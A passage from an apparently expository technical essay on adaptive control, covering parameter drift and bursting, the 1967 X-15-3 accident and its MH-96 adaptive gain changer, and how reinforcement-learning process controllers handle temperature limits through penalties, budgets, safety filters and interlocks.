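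The swings also supply the missing information. Suppose the temperature alternates between 95 and 85 °C, so that y alternates between 1.5 and 0.5. Then φ is (−1.5, 0.5) on the way down and (−0.5, 1.5) on the way up. Because these vectors point in different directions, the data now provide information about both parameters. The rule changes θ1 and θ2 in proportion to −0.75 and +0.25 on the way down, and +0.25 and −0.75 on the way up. Over the whole swing, both estimates fall by the same amount, which is the correction they need. After enough swings, g is back above −1 and the oscillation dies away.

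The recovery may be incomplete because the swings that provide information fade once the loop is stable again, so the estimates can stop well short of their true values. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe the estimates as settling on another set of constants, from which the process can repeat. Espana and Praly (1993) discuss such intermittent bursts in connection with chaos, in which tiny differences in starting conditions lead to very different later behaviour. If the bursts are chaotic, their timing will be hard to predict even with a good model of the plant.

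### Drift without limit

Many designs adapt continuously instead of in steps. Annaswamy and Fradkov consider a plant dx/dt = Ax + bu + v, where x is the plant's state and v is an unknown but bounded disturbance. The controller applies u = kᵀx + r, where r is the command, and adjusts its gains k by the rule

dk/dt = −γ (eᵀPb) x

Here e is the difference between the plant's state and the reference model's state, and P is a fixed matrix from the stability proof. If v is zero, e goes to zero, as the designers intended, but if v is not zero, k can drift to minus infinity.

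A one-variable version shows why. Let the target be x = 0, the plant dx/dt = ax + u + v, the control u = kx and the rule dk/dt = −γx². Since x² is never negative, k can only fall and the feedback can only get stronger. A constant disturbance v keeps x slightly away from zero, so k keeps falling. After a long time, the strength of the feedback is close to the cube root of 3γv²t. It grows without limit, tenfold for every thousandfold increase in elapsed time. The error in x shrinks by the same factor, so an engineer who judged the controller by its error would conclude that it was improving.

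Sufficient excitation prevents the runaway. If ε₀ measures how strongly the reference signal excites the plant, and v_max is the largest disturbance, all signals stay bounded as long as

ε₀ > k₀ · v_max

where k₀ is a constant that depends on the design. Excitation thus has to be large relative to the disturbance. Annaswamy and Fradkov also report a converse: for some systems and disturbances, there is a reference signal under which the gains certainly run away.

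Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) described the instability of slow adaptation as a drift that engineers had not seen in feedback systems with fixed parameters.

### What Rohrs and colleagues showed

Raising the feedback gain does no harm in the one-variable plant, because that plant is modelled as responding at once. In a real reactor, the valve takes time to move and the thermometer takes time to warm up. These effects, called unmodelled dynamics when the controller's model leaves them out, make the plant's response lag behind fast changes in the control action. At some frequency the lag reaches half a cycle, so a correction meant to cool the reactor takes effect when the temperature is already falling. Designers of fixed controllers keep the gain low at that frequency, but an adaptive controller sets its own gain and can raise it too far.

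By 1980, theorists had proved several adaptive controllers stable, but the proofs assumed exact knowledge of the plant's basic structure. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) examined what happens without that knowledge in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. They found that the adaptation mechanism has infinite gain, meaning there is no limit to how much it can amplify its input.

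The controller multiplies the error by a measured signal, integrates the product over time and multiplies the result by the signal again. If the error and the signal contain sine waves of the same frequency and phase, with amplitudes A and C, their product has an oscillating part and a constant part, AC/2. The constant part integrates to ACt/2, and multiplying that by the signal gives a sine wave of amplitude AC²t/2, which grows for as long as the input lasts. If the plant's lag is half a cycle at that frequency, the growing wave reinforces the error that produced it.

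The necessary sine wave can come from the command, if the command varies at a frequency where the plant and the reference model differ. It can also come from a disturbance in the output, which enters both the error and the measured signal. Rohrs and colleagues found the second case more worrying because every plant has persistent disturbances, and a persistent disturbance of any frequency, even a constant one, can cause instability. Their example was the 60 Hz hum from the electricity supply.

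Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues concluded in 1983 that existing adaptive algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs". In the journal version (1985), they limited this verdict to algorithms implemented exactly as the literature described them, on plants with unmodelled dynamics. They also asked how adaptive systems already in service differed from the theoretical ones. Narrowing the claim was sensible, since Annaswamy and Fradkov list commercial adaptive controllers from the 1980s and applications in chemical reactors, paper machines and ship autopilots. The X-15 rocket plane had used adaptive flight control in the 1960s.

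Other researchers had proposed excitation, or varied input, as a remedy. *Interactions Between Excitation and Unmodeled Dynamics in Adaptive Control* (1984) found that it strongly affects whether disturbances and unmodelled dynamics cause trouble. Rohrs and colleagues replied that excitation was not a complete remedy. The inputs that destabilised their controllers were themselves exciting by the usual definition, so excitation at the wrong frequencies does harm. It has to be strong at low frequencies, where the model is accurate, and even then the controller may tolerate only extremely small disturbances.

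### The remedies and their costs

Most remedies add a correction to the update rule. A dead zone switches learning off while the error is small enough that disturbances alone could cause it. If noise accounts for errors of up to 0.3 °C, the reactor's controller would learn only from larger ones. Noise then no longer moves the estimates, but engineers have to know how large it gets, and the controller also ignores small errors caused by a real change in the plant. *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) shows that dead zones do not guarantee protection against large errors when the plant's true parameters vary over time.

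Leakage, which specialists call σ-modification, adds a term −σθ to the rule that continually pulls the estimates toward zero. This keeps the estimates from growing without bound, but makes them slightly wrong even when the data are good. It can also pull them to values that make the system unstable. In the two-parameter reactor with a = 2, every pair with θ2 = θ1 − 1 tracks perfectly, so the data do not correct movement along that line. Weak leakage therefore moves the estimates toward the point on the line nearest to zero, θ1 = 0.5 and θ2 = −0.5, where g would be 1.5. The reactor loses stability on the way, when θ1 falls below 1. This helps explain a finding from earlier research, reported by Cao and colleagues, that adaptive systems without persistent excitation can burst with or without σ-modification.

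It is better to pull the estimates toward a good guess at the true values. Muntwiler, Köhler and Zeilinger tested this idea in *MHE under parametric uncertainty* (2023) on moving horizon estimation, which fits a model to the most recent stretch of data at every step. Their test system received an input only once every 10,000 steps, and two of its sensors had small constant errors. The standard method ties each new parameter estimate to an earlier one. During the quiet periods its parameter estimate drifted steadily away from the truth, and each time an input arrived, its estimate of the system's state was worse than the time before. The researchers identify this behavior as bursting.

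They then tied every estimate to the same fixed guess. During quiet periods, the estimate returned to the guess and stayed bounded. If the guess is wrong, the estimate is biased. Using a longer stretch of data can reduce the bias but requires more computing. In a second simulation, of a car with unknown tyre friction, their method estimated the car's motion better than either the standard method or a model with the friction fixed at the guess. They studied only estimation, without an adaptive controller in the loop, so the result does not prove that the method would stop a reactor from oscillating.

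Projection keeps the estimates inside a set that engineers choose beforehand. If they limited θ1 to values between 1.5 and 2.5, g would stay between −0.5 and 0.5 while a remained at 2. Annaswamy and Fradkov credit projection with making adaptive systems robust even to unmodelled dynamics. In the MIT thesis *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, Hussain similarly argues that adaptation can improve robustness where the unmodelled effects are small. But the set is hard to choose. If the catalyst aged until a was 1.4, the correct θ1 of 1.4 would lie outside the set, while 2.5, still allowed, would give g = −1.1. A wider set would include the correct value for the aged catalyst but also allow more bad values.

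Engineers can also inject a probing signal, for example by moving the reactor's set point up and down by 1 °C, to give the estimator the varied data it needs. But the reactor then spends part of its time at 91 °C, so keeping the full ten-degree margin would mean lowering the average to 89 °C and making less product. As Muntwiler and colleagues point out, extra excitation requires deliberately worse regulation. A plant manager may well object to losing output to disturbances that seem to have no purpose.

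Reusing stored data avoids this. In methods called concurrent learning and composite learning, the controller keeps records from a period of rich signals, such as start-up, and continues to learn from them during quiet periods. These methods need rich signals over only one interval. But the records describe the plant as it was when the controller made them. Records from a fresh catalyst would keep pulling the estimates toward a = 2 long after the catalyst had aged. Discounting old data reduces this error but brings back the original problem, because the informative records gradually lose their weight.

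### Bounded does not mean safe

After the work of the 1980s, theorists could prove that adaptive controllers with such corrections keep all signals bounded. But a proof that the reactor's temperature never exceeds some finite value is of little use if that value is 150 °C and the limit is 100 °C. Tsakalis also points out that researchers usually measured performance by averages such as the root-mean-square error, in which a short burst almost disappears, although the peak temperature determines whether the reactor exceeds its limit. If the reactor ran perfectly for a year apart from half an hour at 10 °C off target, its root-mean-square error would be less than 0.08 °C.

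Tsakalis shows that peaks can be large however small the disturbance is. In a simple example based on his construction, a plant's output is y = θw + d, where w is the input, d is a small disturbance and the true θ is 1. Suppose w and d both happen to be 0.01 during a quiet period. The output is then 0.02, which fits θ = 2 exactly, so any sensible estimator will settle on 2. When w later rises to 1, the estimator predicts an output of about 2, but the plant's actual output is about 1. A disturbance of 0.01 has led to an error of about 1, and the error would have been practically the same if w and d had both been 0.001.

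In the worst case, the error equals the largest input times the greatest distance between the true parameters and any others in the permitted set, plus the small disturbance. A wider projection set therefore allows larger bursts. The plant can also change during a quiet period without affecting the output, leaving the estimator "blind" to the change until the input increases. Tsakalis thought the chance of finding an adaptive controller that gives useful guarantees on peaks without requiring excitation was "at best, remote".

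His result is about the worst case, and he chose the disturbances to produce it. An ordinary plant may never meet that combination of disturbances, and the theory does not estimate how often it would occur. A safety case would need either that estimate or a separate protection, such as the shutdown at 98 °C, that works regardless of what the controller has learned.

Designers can build the limit into the mathematics by using barrier functions, which Annaswamy and Fradkov describe. These functions grow without bound as the state approaches its limit, so proving that a function stays finite also proves that the state stays within the limit. Real equipment complicates such proofs, because a fully open coolant valve cannot open further. When control action is capped, designers can guarantee bounded behaviour from any starting point only for plants that are stable without control. The example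 reactor is unstable without control, so if a burst carried it too far from 90 °C, even a perfect controller would not have enough cooling to bring it back.

### Learning only what the data reveal

Recent work on partial excitation assumes that a plant's data will often be enough to estimate some combinations of parameters but not others. *Composite Learning Adaptive Control under Non-Persistent Partial Excitation* (2024) proves that, under its update rule, errors in the combinations that can be estimated shrink exponentially to zero, while errors in the rest do not change. The plant still reaches its target. In the reactor, such a controller would learn the difference between θ1 and θ2 but leave its estimate of their sum unchanged.

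Cao and colleagues extend this with an algorithm that determines, while running, which combinations of parameters can be identified from the data. Without measurement noise, its estimates of those combinations converge exponentially to their true values. With noise, they converge to the best fit to the data, with older data given less weight. The researchers also connect several estimators that receive different signals. Each estimates what it can from its own data and takes the rest from its neighbours, so the group can identify parameters that no single estimator could. Estimators for two chemical reactors of the same design running at different temperatures might be connected in this way, although differences in the age of their catalysts would weaken the assumption that the reactors share parameters.

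Leaving the unobserved combinations alone prevents noise from moving them, but it does not correct an existing error. In the ageing catalyst example, the sum of θ1 and θ2 stayed at 4.8 while a fell from 2 to 1.7, and only their difference changed, as it would under the new methods. The reactor still became unstable, because the old sum was wrong and the plant changed until that error destabilised it. An estimator that tracks which combinations the data do not determine could at least report them, so that engineers could decide when probing is worthwhile.

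### Neural controllers

A neural network makes the shortage of information worse. At a perfectly steady operating point, the data determine only one combination of parameters, however many parameters there are. That leaves one combination unknown in the two-parameter reactor, and would leave 9,999 unknown in a network with 10,000 adjustable weights that enter the control formula linearly. Muntwiler and colleagues note that neural models of plants generally lack persistent excitation because they have more parameters than the data can determine.

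Annaswamy and Fradkov also raise bursting in an open problem about neural controllers and unanticipated changes in the plant. They consider such a system "highly prone to the bursting phenomenon", with the burst occurring in the combined space of weights, states and inputs. They offer no experiment or incident, so the claim is an extrapolation from the classical cases, though it seems reasonable for networks that keep learning in service. Stability proofs usually cover networks that adjust only their last layer, because convergence is very difficult to prove when the hidden layers are adjusted too. Proofs are also rare for reinforcement learning, which uses a score averaged over possible disturbances, so a good score can hide a rare burst. Cao and colleagues study models in which the unknown parameters enter linearly, so their guarantees do not carry over directly to deep networks.

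A frozen network cannot drift in this sense, which protects the reactor from some failures but exposes it to others. Suppose engineers freeze the two-parameter controller at θ1 = 2.9 and θ2 = 1.9 and the catalyst ages. The reactor becomes unstable when a falls to 1.9, whereas the adaptive controller would have kept it stable until a reached 1.8. The swings then continue until somebody intervenes, because the frozen controller cannot learn from them. But it also lets the average temperature slip from 90 to 89.5 °C before the reactor becomes unstable, which an attentive operator could notice and investigate. The adaptive controller would have corrected that half degree and removed the only visible sign that the plant had changed.

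## What did the loss of the X-15-3 show about adaptive control?

Most of the evidence for bursting comes from mathematics and simulation, but there is also one fatal accident to examine. Between 1959 and 1968, American test pilots flew three X-15 rocket planes to study flight at extreme speeds and heights. A B-52 bomber released the plane at about 45,000 feet, the rocket took it to up to six times the speed of sound, and it glided down to land about 12 minutes after release. The third plane, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. On 15 November 1967 it broke apart in the air, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls this the only aerospace accident to have killed a crew flying with an adaptive control system.

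### How the MH-96 set its gain

An X-15 steered in the atmosphere by tilting its tail surfaces. In dense air a small tilt turned the plane quickly, but at 250,000 feet it had almost no effect, so small rocket jets took over. The MH-96 controller computed how fast the plane should rotate for a given movement of the pilot's stick, compared this with the actual rate, and moved the tail surfaces by the difference times a gain, K.

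The strength of the feedback depends on K · L, where K is the controller's gain and L is the effectiveness of the tail, meaning how strongly a given tilt of the tail turns the plane. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that the loop starts to oscillate when K · L reaches 1. In dense air, where L is 2, K has to stay below 0.5, but in thin air, where L is 0.1, it can rise to 10. If the plane drops back into dense air with K still at 10, K · L is 20, which is 20 times the limit.

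NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how the MH-96 kept K matched to L without measuring the air. It raised the gain until the loop began to tremble on the verge of instability, and then held the trembling below a preset size. Engineers call the gain at that point the critical gain. A filter picked out the frequency at which the loop would start to oscillate, and a circuit compared the size of that signal with a threshold. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, write the comparison as

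y = |G · δ| − k

where δ is the controller's output, G the filter and k the threshold. The gain fell when y was positive and rose when y was negative.

Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, describe the intended gap between the working gain and instability as "nearly zero". The controller found the limit by raising its gain until the system began to oscillate. A reactor controller built this way would increase its response to temperature errors until the temperature began to ripple by a tenth of a degree. A ripple of that size does no harm, but it leaves little margin before instability if the plant changes faster than the gain does, or if something hides the ripple from the controller.

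Both the filter and the threshold were prone to error. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's movements often contained the frequency that the filter was tuned to, so the gain dropped too low. A large, slow signal pushed the electronics to their limits, where the small, fast tremble no longer registered, and the gain rose past its critical value. According to NASA, the MH-96's gain was away from its critical value most of the time, usually without the pilot noticing.

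### Its record over 65 flights

The MH-96 first flew on 20 December 1961, and pilots took it as high as 354,200 feet. The other two X-15s had simpler controllers with fixed gains. Pilots rated the two types about equally for most of a flight but preferred the MH-96 outside the atmosphere and during reentry. Its high gain damped the plane's swings before it reached denser air. With a fixed gain, the swings often lasted into the denser air, where their frequency changed so quickly that a pilot who tried to damp them by hand could easily make them worse.

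NASA also found that designers could build a satisfactory controller without accurate knowledge of the plane's aerodynamics. In a simulator, the MH-96 kept the plane flyable after engineers had altered the plane's stability so much that pilots could not control it unaided. The MH-96 was also reliable, with ten lasting component failures in the 65 flights, of which two affected performance and pilots noticed one. When one of its two channels failed, the other could raise its gain to compensate.

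That compensation kept the plane flying well, but it also hid the failure from the pilot. Pilots complained about other missing cues, because lowering the landing gear no longer tilted the nose and the feel of the stick didn't change as the plane lost speed. Thompson and Welsh write that such an aircraft feels completely solid until the pilot loses control. They attribute these effects mainly to rate command, a separate feature in which the stick sets a rate of rotation, and which a fixed-gain controller can also have.

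Signs of trouble at high gain had appeared from the start. Tremant (1962), in *Operational Experiences and Characteristics of the X-15 Flight Control System*, reported a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation of steady size, in the X-15's ordinary damping system. When engineers connected the MH-96 to a ground simulator, they found something close to a small burst. The mechanical linkages had some play, so when the plane was barely moving, the loop was in effect open and produced no tremble. The gain therefore drifted above its critical value, and the next disturbance large enough to take up the play set the controls shaking. Engineers largely cured the shaking by slowing the servos, the small actuators that carried out the controller's commands, and making the gain fall faster.

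The underlying limit remained. The tail surfaces could move at no more than 26 degrees a second, and the same pair controlled both pitch (nose up or down) and roll. If pitch commands used up all the available speed, none was left for roll. This briefly made the plane uncontrollable in roll on two flights before the accident. In the one that NASA describes in detail, the pilot had commanded only a modest amount of pitch along with some roll, but the pitch gain was at its maximum and far above critical.

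*Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15* (Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi, 2025) likewise describes a controller that often hit its speed limit and oscillated in flight. It also analyses a 1962 flight in which Neil Armstrong tried to push the nose down while an automatic mode of the MH-96 held it up, and he strayed far from his planned course.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

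*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives a timeline to the second. Adams dropped away from the B-52 at 10:30:07 for a flight to about 250,000 feet. One minute later, the motor of an experiment in the right wingtip began to arc. This was the experiment's first use on a high-altitude flight. The arcing disturbed the plane's electrical system until 10:33:53 and put noise into all the data that the plane radioed to the ground. At 10:31:28, Adams reported warning lights for the flight computer and the instruments.

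Some of the noise reached the gain changer, which cut the gain as if the control loop were oscillating too much. In dense air this would hardly have mattered, because the plane handled acceptably even at the minimum gain. But the gain also controlled the rocket jets. Since a high gain normally meant thin air, the jets switched on automatically when the average gain reached 90% of its maximum and switched off when it fell to 60%. Thompson and Welsh found that the noise kept the automatic jets off for nearly all of the flight above the atmosphere, and that Adams had no cockpit indication of this.

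Between 10:31:40 and 10:32:00 the pilot rocked the wings for an experiment and overshot the planned angles, and the nose began to drift slowly to the right. At 10:33:05 he took direct control of the jets with a separate stick on his left. He should have disengaged the MH-96 at the same time, but Barshi and colleagues believe he forgot. He had also switched his main attitude instrument to a special mode, and he seems to have read it as if it were in the normal one. His corrections turned the nose further from the flight path. The automatic jets would have resisted the turn if they had been on.

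The control room did not catch the heading error, and at 10:33:25 it told Adams that he was a little high but in good shape. By the time the plane had fallen to 240,000 feet, it was flying sideways at about five times the speed of sound. At 10:34:01 Adams radioed that he was in a spin. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the accident board later recommended putting a heading indicator in the control room.

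The pilot came out of the spin at 10:34:30, upside down in a steep dive at roughly 120,000 feet. During the spin, his large commands and the fast rotation had hidden the tremble that normally lowered the gain, so every gain had risen to its maximum. Air is more than 15 times as dense at 60,000 feet as at 120,000, so the tail rapidly became more effective as the plane fell. The pitch gain needed to drop just as quickly, but it stayed at its maximum.

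At 10:34:37 the pitch loop went into a limit cycle. The tail swung back and forth through 20 degrees at its maximum speed, taking about three quarters of a second for each sweep. It could not keep up with the commands, so its corrections arrived late and sustained the pitching they should have stopped. It also had no speed left to control roll. Adams could have lowered the gain by hand, but he had no indication that it was the problem, and the plane was throwing him about violently. The plane broke up 17 seconds after the oscillation started, less than five minutes after launch.

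### Two accounts of the cause

Dydek and colleagues asked whether a modern adaptive controller would have saved the plane. They built a simulation in which the X-15 could move and rotate in all three dimensions, added a reconstruction of the MH-96, and represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface 80 seconds into the run. The simulated plane drifted about 15 degrees off heading and went into a spin while the adaptive gain was in a limit cycle. Unlike Adams's plane, it never recovered from the spin.

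They then replaced the MH-96 with a controller that had a stability proof. Its baseline gains came from ten points along the planned flight, and an adaptive part corrected for what the baseline got wrong. One of its improvements concerns saturation. Let e be the gap between the plane's behaviour and that of a reference model, and let e_Δ be the part of the gap that exists because a tail surface has reached its limit. The controller adapts only to the difference,

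e_u = e − e_Δ

With the same simulated fault, the new controller completed the flight, although it spent long periods with the tail at or near its limits. A reactor controller could use the same idea. If the coolant valve is fully open and the temperature is still too high, the remaining error is no evidence that the gain is wrong, so the controller should not learn from it.

The result supports the modern design but is weaker evidence about the accident. Dydek and colleagues worked from radio transcripts because they believed no flight-recorded data from the crash were available, but Thompson and Welsh had published traces of the plane's altitude, attitude, tail movement and pitch gain in 1970. The electrical disturbance ended 44 seconds before the limit cycle began, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent loss of most of one tail surface. Dydek and colleagues also describe a limit on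 how far the simulated tail can tilt but none on how fast, although the real oscillation reached the tail's speed limit. An automatic program flew the simulated plane, so the test could not include a pilot misreading an instrument. The claim that a modern controller would have made all 200 or so X-15 flights safe goes well beyond a test of one trajectory and one fault. Their later article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), is more cautious, describing how the controller and the plane "might have led" to the crash.

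In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) use reconstructed flight data to explain the loss of control by a combination of electrical, flight-control and instrument failures, which affected Adams's decisions as well as the plane's motion. In the companion analysis, Barshi and colleagues trace the accident to managers who had not required environmental testing of the wingtip experiment because they did not class it as critical to flight. They think the plane would very likely have survived if ground control had ended the mission when the malfunctions appeared. They put more weight on the confusing display and Adams's workload than on vertigo, which the original investigators had suspected. They found no evidence that vertigo affected him during the climb or the experiments.

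This account fits the record better, but it does not rule out the adaptive controller as a cause. Barshi and colleagues themselves conclude that the limit cycle produced the forces that destroyed the plane, and that it probably would not have happened if Adams had disengaged the MH-96. The gain changer contributed twice, first by cutting the gain, which switched off the jets, and later by leaving it too high. Thompson and Welsh reached a similar conclusion in 1970. They wrote that an all-electric stick, faster actuators or separate surfaces for pitch and roll might have prevented the failure, but that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", because in theory it was supposed to cope with such practical compromises.

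### How far the case resembles drift

NASA kept flying the X-15-3 after two temporary losses of roll control, and Barshi and colleagues list its tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as a known problem. This partly resembles Vaughan's normalisation of deviance. However, the engineers changed the servos, filters and range of gains in response to problems, and the technical reports do not record whether anyone's standard for an acceptable oscillation loosened over the years. To show organisational drift, a historian would need records of the discussions that followed the two earlier incidents.

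The controller's gain moved past a stability limit without anyone choosing it. But this happened within seconds or minutes, during a flight full of large disturbances, whereas a burst follows a long quiet period. The shaking on the ground simulator was more like bursting than the accident was. The crash therefore gives little support to the idea that adaptive controllers drift toward danger over months or years. It is good evidence that a controller can fail to detect a limit that it finds only by sensing its own oscillation.

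A second way of estimating that limit might have helped. Thompson and Welsh suggested that designers could schedule the gain, setting it in advance for each flight condition. A ceiling on the pitch gain tied to measured air pressure would have forced the gain down as the X-15-3 fell, regardless of what the gain changer detected. NASA had considered it an advantage of the MH-96 that it didn't need such air measurements.

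## Do controllers that optimise efficiency run closer to the limits?

The MH-96 ran close to a stability limit because its designers wanted the highest gain the plane could tolerate. In process control, there is often an economic reason to run close to a limit. If the reactor's controller is rewarded for output, its reward rises with every degree the temperature moves toward 100 °C.

### Why the best operating point is often on a limit

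Suppose that each extra degree raises the reactor's output by 1%, and that this would continue beyond 100 °C if the vessel could withstand it. The controller must maximise output while keeping the temperature at or below 100 °C. At any temperature below 100 °C, a slight increase would raise output, so the best temperature is exactly 100 °C. The best temperature would be below the limit only if output peaked earlier, for example because a side reaction began to waste feed at 94 °C.

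Mathematicians describe the two cases by attaching a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, to the limit. At the best point,

λ ≥ 0 and λ · (T − 100) = 0

The shadow price of a limit, λ, is the rate at which the plant's best achievable output rises as the limit is relaxed. It is zero unless the plant is running at the limit. In the reactor, which is limited to 100 °C, λ is 1% of output per degree, so the plant would gain 1% if its engineers could show that 101 °C was safe. λ therefore measures one part of the cost pressure that Rasmussen described.

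Real temperatures vary, so engineers choose a set point some way below the limit and call the gap the back-off. If the temperature is normally distributed around the set point with standard deviation σ, then

set point = limit − z · σ

where z depends on how often the plant accepts a reading above the limit. For 1 reading in 1,000, z is 3.09. With σ at 2 °C, the back-off is 6.2 °C and the set point is 93.8 °C. Process engineers have long made money this way. They retune a loop or fit a better valve, which reduces the variation, and then move the set point toward the limit.

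A controller can repeat this calculation by itself. Suppose it re-estimates σ from recent readings and finds 1 °C during a season when the feedstock and cooling water are steady. It moves the set point to 96.9 °C, which still satisfies the 1 in 1,000 rule. When σ returns to 2 °C, the limit is about 1.5 standard deviations above the set point, and about 6% of readings exceed it. The move counts as machine-driven drift because the engineers approved the rule but nobody chose the new set point.

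The estimate of 1 °C was right for the calm season, and more data from that season would have confirmed it. The controller also corrects itself slowly. If it uses the last 30 days of readings, half of them still come from the calm season 15 days after the change. Its estimate is then about 1.6 °C and its set point about 95.1 °C, where 0.7% of readings exceed the limit, seven times the accepted rate. Engineers could make the controller lower the set point quickly and raise it slowly. They could also use the σ of the worst season all year, which would lower the set point by three degrees in calm months.

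The accepted rate also has to suit the purpose of the limit. At one reading a minute, 1 in 1,000 means more than one exceedance a day, which may be tolerable for a limit on product quality but not for one that prevents a runaway reaction. The original set point of 90 °C, which is five standard deviations below the limit when σ is 2 °C, would allow one exceedance every six or seven years on the same assumptions. That figure is probably too optimistic, because jammed valves and failed pumps cause large deviations more often than a normal curve fitted to ordinary days predicts.

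The calculation so far leaves out the reactor's alarm and automatic shutdown. At 96.9 °C, the 95 °C alarm would sound almost constantly. Once σ returned to 2 °C, about 29% of readings would be above 98 °C, so the shutdown would soon stop the reactor. The plant would lose production instead of having an accident, unless its managers raised the shutdown temperature to avoid the stoppages.

Plants moved their set points automatically before they used learned controllers. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (Zhuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes real-time optimisation, in which an upper layer calculates the most profitable set point and passes it to a controller below. At each step, model predictive control uses a model to predict the plant's behaviour, finds the best sequence of actions that stays within the limits, and carries out the first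 action. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* points out that a PID controller can account for a temperature limit only indirectly, through its tuning, but also warns that errors in the model can make predictive control perform much worse.

### How reinforcement learning treats a limit

Engineers can impose the 100 °C limit on a learned controller in several ways, which differ in what they guarantee.

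| Method | What it guarantees | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | Nothing about any single reading | The penalty is large enough, and training covered the disturbances that occur in service |
| Limit on the average | Expected total cost stays within a budget | Training has converged, and conditions in service match it |
| Limit on the probability | Violations are rarer than a chosen rate | The estimated distribution is right, or the bound is cautious enough |
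| Safety filter | Every step stays within the limit | The model is accurate, disturbances stay within assumed bounds, and there is enough cooling |
| Independent interlock | The process stops at a fixed point, whatever the controller does | The sensor and valves work, there is enough time to act, and nobody has disconnected it |

Penalties are the most common choice in practice, although a designer can easily make them too small. Let each degree of set point be worth v, and let the penalty be c for each degree above 100 °C. Raising the set point slightly always earns v and costs c only when the temperature is above the limit. The controller's best set point is therefore where

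probability of exceeding the limit = v / c

To limit exceedances to 1 in 1,000 readings, the designer has to make the penalty 1,000 times the value of a degree. If the penalty is only ten times that value and σ is 2 °C, the best set point is 97.4 °C, and 10% of readings exceed the limit. If the reward follows the price of the product, and that price doubles while the penalty stays the same, the controller will let twice as many readings exceed the limit.

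Bloor, Torraca and colleagues (2024), in *PC-Gym*, tested controllers on a simulated chemical reactor whose temperature had to stay between 321 and 327 K. They rewarded one controller only for following a concentration target and penalised another for leaving the temperature range. The violation rate was 7.27% without the penalty and 0.03% with it. It was zero for a model predictive controller that had a perfect model and knew every disturbance in advance. The paper defines the rate as the share of runs that contain any violation. But if the rates come from the 50 runs of 60 steps in its comparison, they must be shares of steps, because one run in 50 would be 2%, while one step in 3,000 is 0.03%. In that case, the controller without the penalty spent 218 steps outside the range and may have left it in every run.

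In another test, Bloor and colleagues trained two controllers to hold a reactor at 340 K while the feed temperature jumped to a random value between 330 and 370 K. One learned to react strongly and the other gently. Within that range, the strong controller did better, with an average shortfall of 77 against the perfect-model controller, compared with 139 for the gentle one. At 375 K, only five degrees outside the range, the strong controller overreacted and caused a large spike in the reactor's temperature. Its shortfall was then 525, compared with 408 for the gentle one, so choosing between them by their scores in the training range would have meant picking the one that did worse at 375 K.

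A constrained Markov decision process replaces the fixed penalty with a budget. The controller incurs a cost whenever it does something unsafe, and training looks for the behaviour π that solves

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r is the expected total reward, J_c the expected total cost and d the budget. The usual method is to subtract λ times the cost from the reward and adjust λ after each round of training:

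new λ = max(0, old λ + η · (J_c − d))

The constant η sets how fast λ changes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned penalty for violations, which rises when the cost is over budget and can fall when the controller is cautious. Designers therefore don't have to guess the right penalty, but the budget limits only the average cost across runs. Suppose a run lasts 1,000 steps, each unsafe step costs 1 and the budget is 25. A controller would comply if 39 runs out of 40 were safe throughout and the other was unsafe at every step. In their survey of process engineering, Bloor and colleagues call such constraints typically insufficient for most engineering systems.

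Engineers can instead limit the probability of a violation, but they need to know something about the distribution. Cantelli's inequality requires only its mean and standard deviation. For any distribution, the chance of exceeding the mean by k standard deviations is at most 1/(1 + k²). Guaranteeing a chance of at most 1 in 1,000 this way requires a k of 31.6, so the reactor with σ at 2 °C would have to run at 37 °C. Assuming a normal distribution raises that by 57 degrees, to 93.8 °C. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) presents a training method that is conservative in the same way, though less extreme. In simulation, its violation rates settled at between a quarter and a half of the researchers' limits.

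### Limits enforced at every step

A safety filter checks each action before the plant carries it out and replaces any that would be unsafe. Checking the temperature alone is not enough, because a reactor at 99 °C, though below its limit, may be heating too quickly for even full cooling to stop it in time. The filter has to keep the plant within the set of states from which some way of controlling it can avoid failure forever, whatever the disturbance. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) calls this set the viability kernel.

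One type of filter uses a control barrier function. For the reactor, let h = 100 − T be the remaining margin. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

h(next step) ≥ (1 − α) · h(now)

With α at 0.1 and steps of a minute, the temperature can use up at most a tenth of the remaining margin each minute. It can rise from 90 to 91 °C, then to 91.9 °C, and so on without ever reaching 100 °C. But the filter relies on a model to predict the next temperature. If the real reactor always heats by 0.5 °C a minute more than the model predicts, the temperature can settle as high as 105 °C. There the rule requires the temperature to fall by a tenth of the 5 °C excess each minute, and the 0.5 °C error exactly cancels that correction. If engineers know how large the error can get, they can adjust the rule to allow for it.

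Rao and colleagues also point out that filters act only near the boundary, which makes control jittery when the underlying controller repeatedly issues commands that would cross it. They propose training one controller for both performance and safety, and prove that it keeps the system safe once the learning has converged. The proof covers systems with a finite number of states. It does not cover their simulations with neural networks, in which they found near-zero violations after training. A plant would need some other protection while its controller is still learning.

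An interlock such as the reactor's shutdown at 98 °C relies on neither the controller nor a model, so it can protect against a badly chosen penalty as well as a faulty model. Designers can also put the learned controller above one that enforces limits. Bloor and colleagues describe a design in which a learning program schedules the plant for profit and a model predictive controller below it keeps the plant within its constraints.

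### Instability near the boundary

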